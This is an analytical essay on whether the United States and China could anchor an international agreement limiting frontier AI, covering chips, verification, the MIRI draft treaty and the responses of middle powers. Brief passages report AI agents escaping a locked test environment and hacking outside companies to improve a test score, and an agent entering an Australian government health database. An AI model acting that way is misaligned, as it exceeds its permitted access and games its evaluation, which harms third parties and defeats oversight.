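Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, as Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Whoever is right, distillation matters for any future limit. If negotiators capped the computing power used to train a model, a distilled model could stay under the cap and still have many of the abilities that worried them. Companies in other countries could use the same method.

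### The firms in between

Neither the United States nor China can make the best AI chips alone. Production depends on several other countries, and in some of them one or two firms have almost no competitors.

| Step | Leading firms | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | United States |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |
| Chemicals and tools that prepare the silicon for printing | Tokyo Electron, JSR and others | Japan |
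| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-speed memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

In 1922 the five signatories promised not to build oversized warships for anyone else. They hardly needed outside help to keep the promise, because they had the main shipyards that could build such ships. The United States and China would need the cooperation of the Dutch, Japanese, South Koreans and Taiwanese to make a similar promise about chips.

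The United States has strong influence over these suppliers, and China has much less. The United States restricted exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls on equipment in 2023 after months of American pressure. The United States also claims authority over some foreign products made with American technology, and ASML builds the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego. But Washington had to negotiate with the Japanese and Dutch governments, and each wrote its own rules.

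The suppliers therefore fit more naturally in an American coalition than in an American–Chinese one. Their governments have spent years helping the United States keep equipment from China, and under a joint agreement with Beijing they would have to enforce rules alongside the country those controls target.

Taiwan poses a special difficulty because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's leading AI chips, but few states recognise Taiwan's government and Beijing claims the island as part of China. Taiwan could hardly sign a treaty that China had helped to draft. East Germany could sign the 1963 test ban in Moscow, which recognised it, although Washington did not. A similar arrangement would be harder for Taiwan, because neither Washington nor Beijing recognises its government.

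### Trust and rivalry

British and American admirals planned for war with each other in 1921, but their governments had just won a war together, and neither claimed territory that the other might have to defend. The United States and China are much further apart. In early September Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Less than three weeks later his government agreed to the dialogue. In Shenzhen Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan. In the interview where he described the military understanding, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

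The better comparison is with the United States and the Soviet Union, which signed the test ban in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They still distrusted each other, so they chose limits they could check for themselves, such as a ban on tests in the atmosphere, which instruments outside the country could detect. Foreign observers could also count the battleships in a harbour, but they would find it much harder to tell from outside whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or running a search engine.

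The United States and China also trade with each other far more than the Cold War superpowers ever did. Bessent said on 10 November that the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), and he described plans for lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Trade gives both governments something to lose if relations collapse. It also gives each a way to hurt the other, so disputes unrelated to AI can harm the AI talks.

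Much now depends on the two presidents. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump telling Xi that "as long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem. Trump leaves office in January 2029 at the latest. The talks that Biden and Xi began lasted one meeting, and the new dialogue has no more legal protection than those had.

### What they could offer or deny others

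The 1922 treaty gave other countries little reason to want the goodwill of Britain and America, since few of them were planning to buy battleships. But almost every government wants AI for its economy and armed forces. The United States can offer or withhold advanced chips, data-centre services and access to the best models. China can offer capable models for free, and it refines most of the world's rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets and much electronic equipment. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare-earth exports, then suspended them as part of the trade truce.

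So far each country has used these advantages to win its own partners. By mid-November the United States had signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries. When a reporter asked about it on 16 November, Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and criticised closed and exclusive "small circles" (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

While the United States and China compete, neither can put much pressure on a country that refuses to join an AI agreement. For example, a government that values signing at 6 and staying out at 7 would refuse. If Washington cut off its access to American chips and models, staying out might be worth only 3, and it would sign. But if it could still download a Chinese model that can do most of the same tasks, staying out might be worth 6.5, and it would still refuse. The two countries would therefore have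 to act together to have what Gruber calls go-it-alone power.

Open-weight models also limit what the two countries could do together. Once thousands of people have copies of a model, its developer cannot recall it the way a navy can scrap a battleship. A joint ban on publishing models would therefore affect only future ones, and other countries could keep improving those they already had. China would also give up more than America, because Chinese companies have won many foreign users by publishing their models, while the leading American companies mostly sell access to models they keep private. The Chinese government would expect a large concession in return, probably on chips.

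### Whether each can bind its own developers

The ships Hughes offered to scrap belonged to the American government. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 1, the navy stopped work, and no private owner could keep building a battleship without a buyer. Congress could also end a naval race by refusing to fund it. AI developers, by contrast, raise most of their own money. In the data Pilz and colleagues studied, companies' share of computing power rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025.

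The US government has more power over chip exports than over model development. In 2023 Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that no known model had reached, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but the reports go to the state. To warn China about an accident at an American laboratory, the federal government needs its own way of learning about it quickly.

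Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Reuters before the September talks that China had asked whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, according to ThePrint. By then American officials had begun to review some models but had not published their criteria.

Beijing has more direct authority. Rules issued in 2023 require companies to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment if they offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The Communist Party can also put pressure on a company without going to court. But the 2023 rules mainly concern the content that public services may produce, and they exempt models not offered to the public, so a dangerous model could exist for months before the rules applied. China's leaders could order a laboratory to stop training such a model, but foreigners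 would struggle to confirm that it had obeyed.

Both governments could therefore make promises about their own armed forces more easily than about their companies. American negotiators would need a new law, or voluntary commitments from competing firms, before they could confidently offer a limit on AI training. A treaty would also need 67 votes in the Senate if every senator voted. A president could make an executive agreement alone, but the next president could drop it.

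### Whether this is a core yet

The existing understandings between the United States and China meet none of the three tests for a two-power core. The two countries have not settled the main terms of a wider agreement before other countries, because they have settled hardly any terms. The closest they have come is the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, a single sentence that other nuclear powers could adopt without giving up much.

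Other states have had no agreement to sign, so nobody can tell whether they would accept terms they disliked. Some already live with rules they did not write, such as the American limits on renting AI chips to Chinese companies. But the United States made those rules against China, so a data-centre owner in a third country who loses Chinese customers is subject to American power rather than to terms the two powers agreed.

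The test of withdrawal is the least useful so far. Either country could end the dialogue by not turning up, but that is true of any talks between two parties. The test would become useful only if other governments accepted limits that depended on the pair.

The United States and China would be hard to replace in any agreement that did limit frontier AI, because of their control of models and computing power. On present figures, no outside power could spoil an agreement between them as Japan could in 1921, but the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could make one much harder to enforce.

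## The case for starting with a US–China agreement, and the case against signing one

Because the United States and China lead in AI, some writers want them to agree on rules first and bring in other countries later. Several American critics oppose such an agreement because they think the country in front would lose most by signing, and some of them expect China to cheat.

### Why begin with two

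Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made an early case for starting with a US–China agreement in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They argued that only these two countries had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most advanced models, which gave them a brief chance to set limits before the technology spread. They drew on the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union competed in almost everything but built the non-proliferation regime together because a third country with a bomb could threaten either of them.

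They wanted Biden and Xi to begin modestly, by talking in private with advice from scientists in both countries. Formal negotiations among countries with advanced AI programmes would follow, and eventually an agency like the IAEA. They dismissed proposals for a pause in AI development or a world body to control it, writing that no great power had ever given up a new technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival.

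Bargaining should also be faster with fewer parties, which matters because AI changes within months. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the 1963 test ban in less than two weeks. But three delegations spent six weeks at Geneva in 1927 without reaching an agreement, so having few parties helps only when their aims are compatible.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. On these estimates, an agreement between the two countries would not be enough, but it would give them time to bring in everyone else.

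### A full design

Scher and Abecassis belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants the world to stop short of superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. They wrote a complete draft treaty as an illustration, and accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign it. Under the draft, an Executive Council would run the coalition, and its first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto.

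The draft sets limits below what its leading members already have, as did the naval treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent. It measures training by the number of arithmetic operations and bans any run above 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that many. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, whichever country it is in. Smaller runs need no permission. The draft lets people keep using existing models but limits any further round of training to 10²³ operations.

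Members would have 120 days to move their larger clusters of AI chips into declared buildings, where inspectors could monitor them. The rule would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small firm could hardly break the ban by accident.

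The draft also bans research into more efficient training, because better methods would undo the limits. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate at which the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring training runs of that size. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, believes efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year, which would shorten the period to two years or less.

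Other countries would join on these terms:

| | United States and China | Other members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say over the rules | A veto each | May make suggestions and attend reviews | None |
| Buying AI chips | Normally yes, with tracking | Normally yes, with tracking | Normally no |
| Buying chip-making machines | Only if both agree | Only if both agree | Normally no |
| Large chip clusters | In declared, monitored buildings | In declared, monitored buildings | None with the coalition's consent |
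| Regular budget | Both pay | Nothing to pay | Nothing to pay |

A member would also have to outlaw the banned research, protect whistleblowers and admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. In return it could keep using AI and buying chips. Non-members might still rent monitored computing power in member countries, though the coalition could end that too. If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and first surrender or disable its large clusters, whereas Japan kept its whole fleet when it left the naval treaties.

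Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join. The draft would deliberately give its two founders go-it-alone power by making staying out much worse than it is now. It would also give the other members lower status than the Cold War treaties did. Under the 1963 test ban, an amendment needed the approval of all three sponsors and a majority of all members. Under the draft, the two founders could amend the treaty by themselves. The Dutch government would need both Chinese and American consent before ASML could sell a machine to another member. The Council could admit more states, but only if both founders agreed.

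The draft suggests modelling inspections of Taiwan's chip factories on those of its nuclear plants. Taiwan is outside the NPT but lets the IAEA inspect the plants under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Beijing would have to tolerate a similar arrangement for the chip factories, which matter far more to it than the nuclear plants do.

### Smaller first steps

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score in a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the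 frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development here means using AI to build better AI.

The letter argued that no company or country would slow down alone, and that nobody had the means to do so together. It did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the companies wanted government-backed rules binding them all at once and a way to verify that a slowdown was real. The letter did not name China, but one signatory, Dean Ball of OpenAI, wrote that the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with" and that other countries would follow.

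The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the letter. The signatories made up about 4 per cent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to a count quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who thought pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan was better than panic. The letter shows that many senior researchers are worried, but it is weak evidence that they support any particular treaty.

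Two think tanks turned the request into proposals for the official talks that began in September. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the governments concentrate on the danger of losing control of AI. It proposed an emergency channel, an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat", a regular working group, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the presidents. The two governments have since agreed to set up a channel and keep talking, but they have published neither a definition nor a joint statement.

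The Center for American Progress argued that the talks required only self-interest, not trust. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the Party probably expects such a system to come from a hurried American laboratory rather than a Chinese one. The United States would also benefit from publishing safety research, even if China published none, because Chinese developers could use it to make their models safer. Bessent was not persuaded to slow down, saying on 8 September that "we can't pause because the Chinese won't pause."

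The Institute for Progress was more cautious. It wanted the two countries to write shared guidelines for managing automated AI research and to discuss which verification tools they might one day use. If research passed an agreed danger threshold, developers would move staff and chips from the riskiest work to safety research or to new uses for existing models. American and Chinese companies had already signed common safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

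It also gave other countries a role from the start, because American and Chinese developers use so many chips abroad. The White House has said that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips it accessed through a cloud service in Thailand. Inspectors who visited only American and Chinese data centres would have missed that training.

### The case for talking without signing

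The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written a week before the Beijing summit of May 2026, supports talks but opposes any binding limit. The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, wants the two countries to identify shared dangers and set up crisis channels. It fears that officials who need results from a summit will gradually move from these steps to commitments.

The main worry about signing a treaty is that it would bind only the side that obeyed it. In 1922 navies could count and weigh ships. AI has no equivalent of tonnage, because a model's size is a poor guide to its ability. Permitted research also looks the same as forbidden research. If the United States restrained its companies, others could catch up or overtake them, and Americans might not know until it was too late.

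In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published in the journal of the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control for two reasons. The first is that American courts and agencies would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party could quietly excuse Chinese companies. The second is that China is behind, so anything that slows the United States helps it.

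They consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. They would rather deny China chips, chip-making machines, cloud services and skilled people for as long as America and its allies control them, which they estimate will be five to ten years.

Their argument about unequal enforcement is hard to dismiss. An American company can be sued or investigated in public, and its employees can talk to reporters, while a secret Chinese project would face much less exposure. Their evidence about China is thinner, because the arms-treaty cheating they describe was German and Soviet, and their examples of Chinese bad faith come mainly from trade.

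Their alternative also depends on some of the same tools as a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg cite, as evidence that present controls work badly, the case of three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought such chips through cloud services. A government that cannot find smuggled chips would struggle both to verify a treaty and to keep chips from China.

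### R Street's naval history

The R Street Institute uses the Washington treaty as its first warning. By its account, Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building warships without restriction, while the other signatories had organised their navies around limits Japan no longer accepted.

This account compresses several years of events. Japan gave notice in 1934, but the old ceilings bound it until the end of 1936, when they lapsed for everyone. After that, Britain and the United States still limited the size of their ships and guns, but by 1938 they had raised both limits in response to Japan.

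The treaties also did little to keep the American fleet small, because for years Congress paid for fewer ships than they allowed. The freeze on Pacific bases would be a better example for R Street, because the United States could not quickly make up for it once it ended. But Hughes had doubted that Congress would ever pay for the bases.

R Street's second cautionary example, the Biological Weapons Convention, is stronger, because the Soviet Union did cheat on it. But R Street is wrong that the convention and the Washington naval treaty failed for the same reason. Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving the naval treaty, whereas the Soviet Union hid its violations of a convention that had no inspections. The convention also did not cause the United States to give up its biological weapons, which Nixon had renounced in 1969, more than two years before the convention opened for signature.

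### Whether a slowdown would freeze an American lead

Chinese critics have reason to suspect that a slowdown would keep China behind, though American critics fear it would help China catch up. Beijing already complains that American chip controls are meant to hold back its development. In June 2026 Bessent said China was "trailing substantially" and that the United States wanted to "keep that lead", in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose remarks appear on the website of its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, says three American administrations in a row have treated China as their most important competitor in AI.

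Shortly before the September talks, China's state broadcaster published two conditions that many observers took to be official. The Americans had to separate real security threats from technological competition and show that any rules would bind their own companies. Neither condition mentions a frozen lead, so the objection is partly an inference, but the first is clearly aimed at safety rules that would also help the Americans win that competition.

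The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has largely met the second condition. Washington used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, while its system for reviewing new models exempts Chinese open-weight models. But that system is secret, so Beijing has little reason to be impressed by it.

American proposals can add to the suspicion. The Institute for Progress puts the American lead at about eight months and wants to extend it to more than two years with tighter chip controls, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. An American official might see this as ordinary preparation for a bargain, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should agree to slow down after the gap had tripled.

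The American and Chinese fears can both be justified, because they apply to different rules. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and the two countries otherwise advance at the same speed. A fixed ceiling four months beyond today's best American model would stop the Americans after four months and the Chinese after twelve, and the lead would disappear. If a rule instead halved both countries' speed, China would take sixteen months rather than eight to reach today's American level. A complete halt would preserve the lead for as long as the halt lasted.

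Japan's complaint in the 1920s resembles this one only in part. The naval treaty set a 5:5:3 ratio for Britain, the United States and Japan, and Japanese officers resented the lower rank as well as the limit on ships. For years, though, Japan's fleet was closer to America's than the ratio implied. Scher and colleagues' draft gives China the same training limits as the United States and an equal veto, but China would start with far less computing power.

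Katō Tomosaburō accepted the lower number because he expected Japan to fall further behind in a race. In January 2026, leading figures at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu were nearly as pessimistic, saying China had only a slim chance of catching up, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). If they are right, a freeze would protect China, much as the 1922 treaty protected Japan. If Chinese leaders think they are catching up, they have more reason to do what the Soviet Union did in 1946, when it rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. It had its own bomb three years later, and helped write the NPT only as a nuclear power.

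Katō also got the freeze on American bases in return. The nearest equivalent for China would be access to chips. Under the draft treaty China could normally buy AI chips, but the United States could still veto its purchases of the machines that make them. China would remain dependent on foreign suppliers, and American critics would object even to the chip sales.

### Whether either side could catch the other cheating

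R Street's objection would be much weaker if each country could check what the other was doing. Checking is easier for some rules than for others. The table uses Scher and colleagues' figures for how fast clusters of H100 chips could train a model and how hard the clusters would be to find. The third column applies the same speeds to 10²⁶ operations, the level at which Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report.

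| H100 chips in a secret cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Could outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Easily |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Over 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Perhaps not |

Inspectors would have a good chance of enforcing a limit of 10²⁶, because a cluster small enough to hide would take years to exceed it. A stricter limit of 10²⁴ might make the world safer if everyone obeyed it, but it would be much harder to enforce, because a thousand hidden chips could exceed it in under two weeks. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

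Engineers are working on ways to monitor the chips in declared buildings. Inspectors could record the traffic between machines, then rerun a sample of the declared work and see whether the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips, which are good enough for running a finished model but not for training a large one. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm amodo, describes a pilot of the rerunning method on one rack of Nvidia chips and reports that another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team try to defeat its monitoring. Amodo makes its money from this work, which gives it a reason to be optimistic. A treaty would need such tools to work in thousands of buildings against a government determined to defeat them.

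Automated AI research, the activity that most worried the signatories of the July letter, may be the hardest to check. It consists largely of running existing models, so inspectors could not detect it just by looking for large training runs. Dodge and Hochberg's point about the legal brief and the cyberattack applies fully here. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that models were not yet good enough at research for this gap to matter much. A year later the Institute for Progress cited a test on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent and two human researchers by 23 per cent.

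The draft treaty has a political weakness as well. Inspecting a suspected secret site requires the Council's consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Neither could be sure of getting inspectors into a suspected site in the other country, although a veto would itself arouse suspicion and both countries would continue to spy on each other.

The Institute for Progress wants the United States to pay for prototypes, test sites and a fully verifiable data centre before anyone decides on a treaty. R Street could support most of that without giving up its principle, since research on inspection doesn't limit anyone's AI. Dodge and Hochberg would still object, because they doubt that governments act on the violations they discover. They point out that the victors of the First World War knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing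 effective about it.

Under the draft treaty, the last resort against a violation is force, which neither the United States nor China could use against the other without risking nuclear war. If one of them cheated, the other would be more likely to start building again. That worked tolerably well against Japan in 1938 because battleships took years to build, but with AI the honest side might have only weeks to respond.

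## The case of the middle and outside powers

Supporters of a US–China agreement on AI mostly treat other governments as later additions, and its American critics hardly consider them. Many of these governments want to help write the rules from the start. An accident with an American or Chinese model can happen on their territory, some of them make machines and chips that the United States and China need, and they have little reason to enforce terms they did not help set. In September 2026 the leaders of twenty countries signed a joint appeal, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models.

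### Harm outside the two leading countries

On 23 September 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an AI agent belonging to OpenAI had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That same week Trump and Xi agreed to set up their channel for reporting AI incidents, which will connect only Washington and Beijing. An American official deciding whether to use it would probably ask whether an incident threatened China. A break-in at an Australian agency might not qualify, and even if it did, the warning would go to Beijing rather than Canberra.

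Two governments negotiating alone may also overlook harms that neither suffers. The United States and China both have good reason to keep AI models from helping people make biological weapons, since an epidemic could reach either country. They have less reason to check whether a model's safeguards work as well in Swahili as in English or Chinese.

Enforcing a limit on AI training would also require the cooperation of Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese suppliers, and of countries such as Thailand where Chinese companies rent American chips. India's refusal to sign the NPT showed that a determined government could reject terms that two superpowers had drafted.

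These are better arguments for consulting other countries early than for giving each of them a veto. Forty governments working by consensus failed to agree on a radiological weapons treaty in the 1980s. But the American and Soviet drafts of 1967 left one article blank and were still open to amendment, and other states used both opportunities to shape the text.

### The cut-off of June 2026

At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

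Officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen uncovered only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an interest in playing down the danger, but it had also let outsiders, including Britain's AI Security Institute, test Fable's safeguards before release. The American order then cut off British users from a model that British officials had helped to test.

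Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that in late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It relaxed the remaining controls on 30 June. Selected American organisations therefore got the model back before any foreign ones did.

The United States had long restricted chip exports, but cutting foreigners off from a finished model went further. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it an escalation in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The Dutch members of parliament Klos and Dassen responded within four days. Their *Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen* (2026) proposed that the availability of AI should not depend on other countries' unilateral decisions, and asked the government to help Europe build leading models of its own.

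The Dutch government answered parliament's questions about the episode on 31 August. Aerdts (2026), in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*, confirmed that Washington had given the Dutch no warning, that Europeans had had no say and no right of appeal, and that no European model was as good as the two they had lost. She thought that a ban on a single model would do little damage to Dutch competitiveness, because companies had enough good alternatives, but that similar decisions might do more harm in future. When members of parliament asked whether the United States could use access for geopolitical pressure, she acknowledged the dependence but did not say whether it could.

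The June order shows that a dispute between American officials and an American company can deprive foreign hospitals, banks and ministries of a tool overnight. It is poor evidence of blackmail, since Washington demanded nothing from foreign governments in return for lifting it. The order did little damage, partly because users could switch to other models, including open-weight ones, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. If the United States and China ever restricted access together, users elsewhere would have fewer alternatives.

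### Summits without Europe

The economist Alicia García Herrero saw Xi's state visit to Washington in September as further proof that Europe had no say. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had endorsed a slower pace of AI development on 16 September, and eight EU governments had signed the Call for Control. In *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, García Herrero (2026) argued that neither step had any effect on Trump and Xi. She uses "N-2" to mean all countries except the leading two.

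Europe missed little by being absent from the September summit between Trump and Xi. By García Herrero's own account, the summit produced little more than an incident line, a longer trade truce and a promise to meet again. Nothing the two leaders settled limited what a European company or government could do. In 1921, by contrast, Hughes kept France out of the talks on ratios while the other powers were deciding how large the French fleet could be.

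European unease grew in November, when President Vladimir Putin of Russia joined Trump and Xi for a three-way meeting in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *As Trump courts Xi and Putin, middle powers make their own moves* (2026), Trump called it "bigger than Yalta", referring to the 1945 conference at which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union divided up post-war Europe. The meeting produced broad pledges on subjects such as UN reform, energy and nuclear risks (Wählisch, *Shenzhen summit shows the power the US, China and Russia wield*, 2026).

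The columnist Gideon Rachman called the three presidents' meeting "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling" in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026). The presidents had agreed on nothing significant, but he thought smaller nations were already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI would make this worse. Eyal (2026), in *Yalta 2.0 at Shenzhen?*, objected to the new format itself, in which the three powers able to settle Europe's security met without any Europeans.

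The three-way meeting is weak evidence about AI in particular. Russia is not among the leaders in the technology, and Bryant (2026), in *Trump and the authoritarian bros*, saw no sign that the three men had seriously considered AI. Trump and Xi had a separate discussion about it that day.

### The Call for Control

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched the Call on 21 September, as world leaders gathered at the United Nations. Researchers at leading AI companies had been warning publicly that development was moving too fast. Støre told a Norwegian news agency that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in, according to Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026).

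*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the full text and the official list of names. The text is short and contains three requests.

| Addressed to | Request | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks | Who makes the tests mandatory, and what happens to a model that fails |
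| Governments and regional organisations | Common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in every region | Which incidents count, and who pays |
| UN member states | Use of existing bodies, and exploration of a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds | Where the thresholds lie, and whether the institution could stop anything |

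The signatories set no deadline for any of this, and the Call does not propose a limit on training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban whole classes of research and send inspectors into data centres. But no government has endorsed that draft, while countries as different as Iceland and Bahrain accepted the Call's vaguer wording.

The official launch list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, perhaps because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. Eleven of the 20 countries are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

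Neither the United States nor China had joined the Call, nor had Britain, France, Japan or India. Of the four places whose firms supply the two leaders with chips and chip-making equipment (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan), only the Netherlands had joined. No Latin American country had joined, although Mexico had led the bargaining over the NPT. The Call remained open to new signatories, but at its launch it included a minority of the middle powers and few of those that had something the leaders could not easily replace.

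### Different answers to dependence

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has worked hardest to unite the middle powers. In January 2026 he urged them to act together, and by November he had finished trade talks with the Philippines and moved closer to an economic pact with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

 

His deals so far are mostly about trade, but Canada has also looked for AI partners. In March it agreed with Norway to explore joint work on frontier models designed for safety from the outset, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026).

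Carney still deals with the great powers, and in Shenzhen he and Xi extended a tariff deal through 2028. Japan does not have that option, because it relies on American forces to deter China, Russia and North Korea, and its relations with Beijing are at their worst in years. AsiaOne reports that it has instead sought critical minerals and closer ties elsewhere in Asia. West Germany was in a similar position in the 1960s, when its need for American protection made refusing the NPT too risky. A middle-power coalition on AI would therefore include some governments that are much freer than others to defy Washington.

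Britain has tried to position itself as a go-between. It did not sign the Call at its launch, but Stanciuc reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. The United States and China are both members, so both would take part, though either could block a consensus. On 12 November Britain and Norway also agreed to share methods for testing advanced AI and to make their approaches to governing it more compatible, but the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that this creates no legal obligations. Burnham would have less leverage than Balfour, who had the world's largest fleet behind him when he mediated between Hughes and Katō in 1921. Britain's respected testing institute is useful to both leaders but gives neither much reason to make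 concessions.

Another answer is to build more AI at home. On 3 July the Dutch government (2026) published an international AI strategy whose aims include greater "AI sovereignty", according to NL Digital Government. France and Germany are working with the European Commission on a public-private organisation to develop advanced models, and the Dutch have expressed conditional interest. But in March the Dutch government told parliament that its budget had no room for a European scheme to build very large AI computing centres. When asked after the June cut-off to reconsider, Aerdts replied that the market should finance such centres in full.

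Every country has a voice at the United Nations, whether or not it has data centres. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. The panel has already published an account of how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July 2026, so governments without their own experts need not rely on the company's account alone. At the Assembly's debate in September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from 5 four years earlier.

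On 23 September, France used its turn chairing the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting focused on the risks of frontier AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China took the opposite position, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. The United States and China can veto Council decisions, but so can Britain and France. If the two ever wanted the Council to endorse an AI agreement, London and Paris could demand changes first. That would give them more power over the text than anyone gains by signing the Call.

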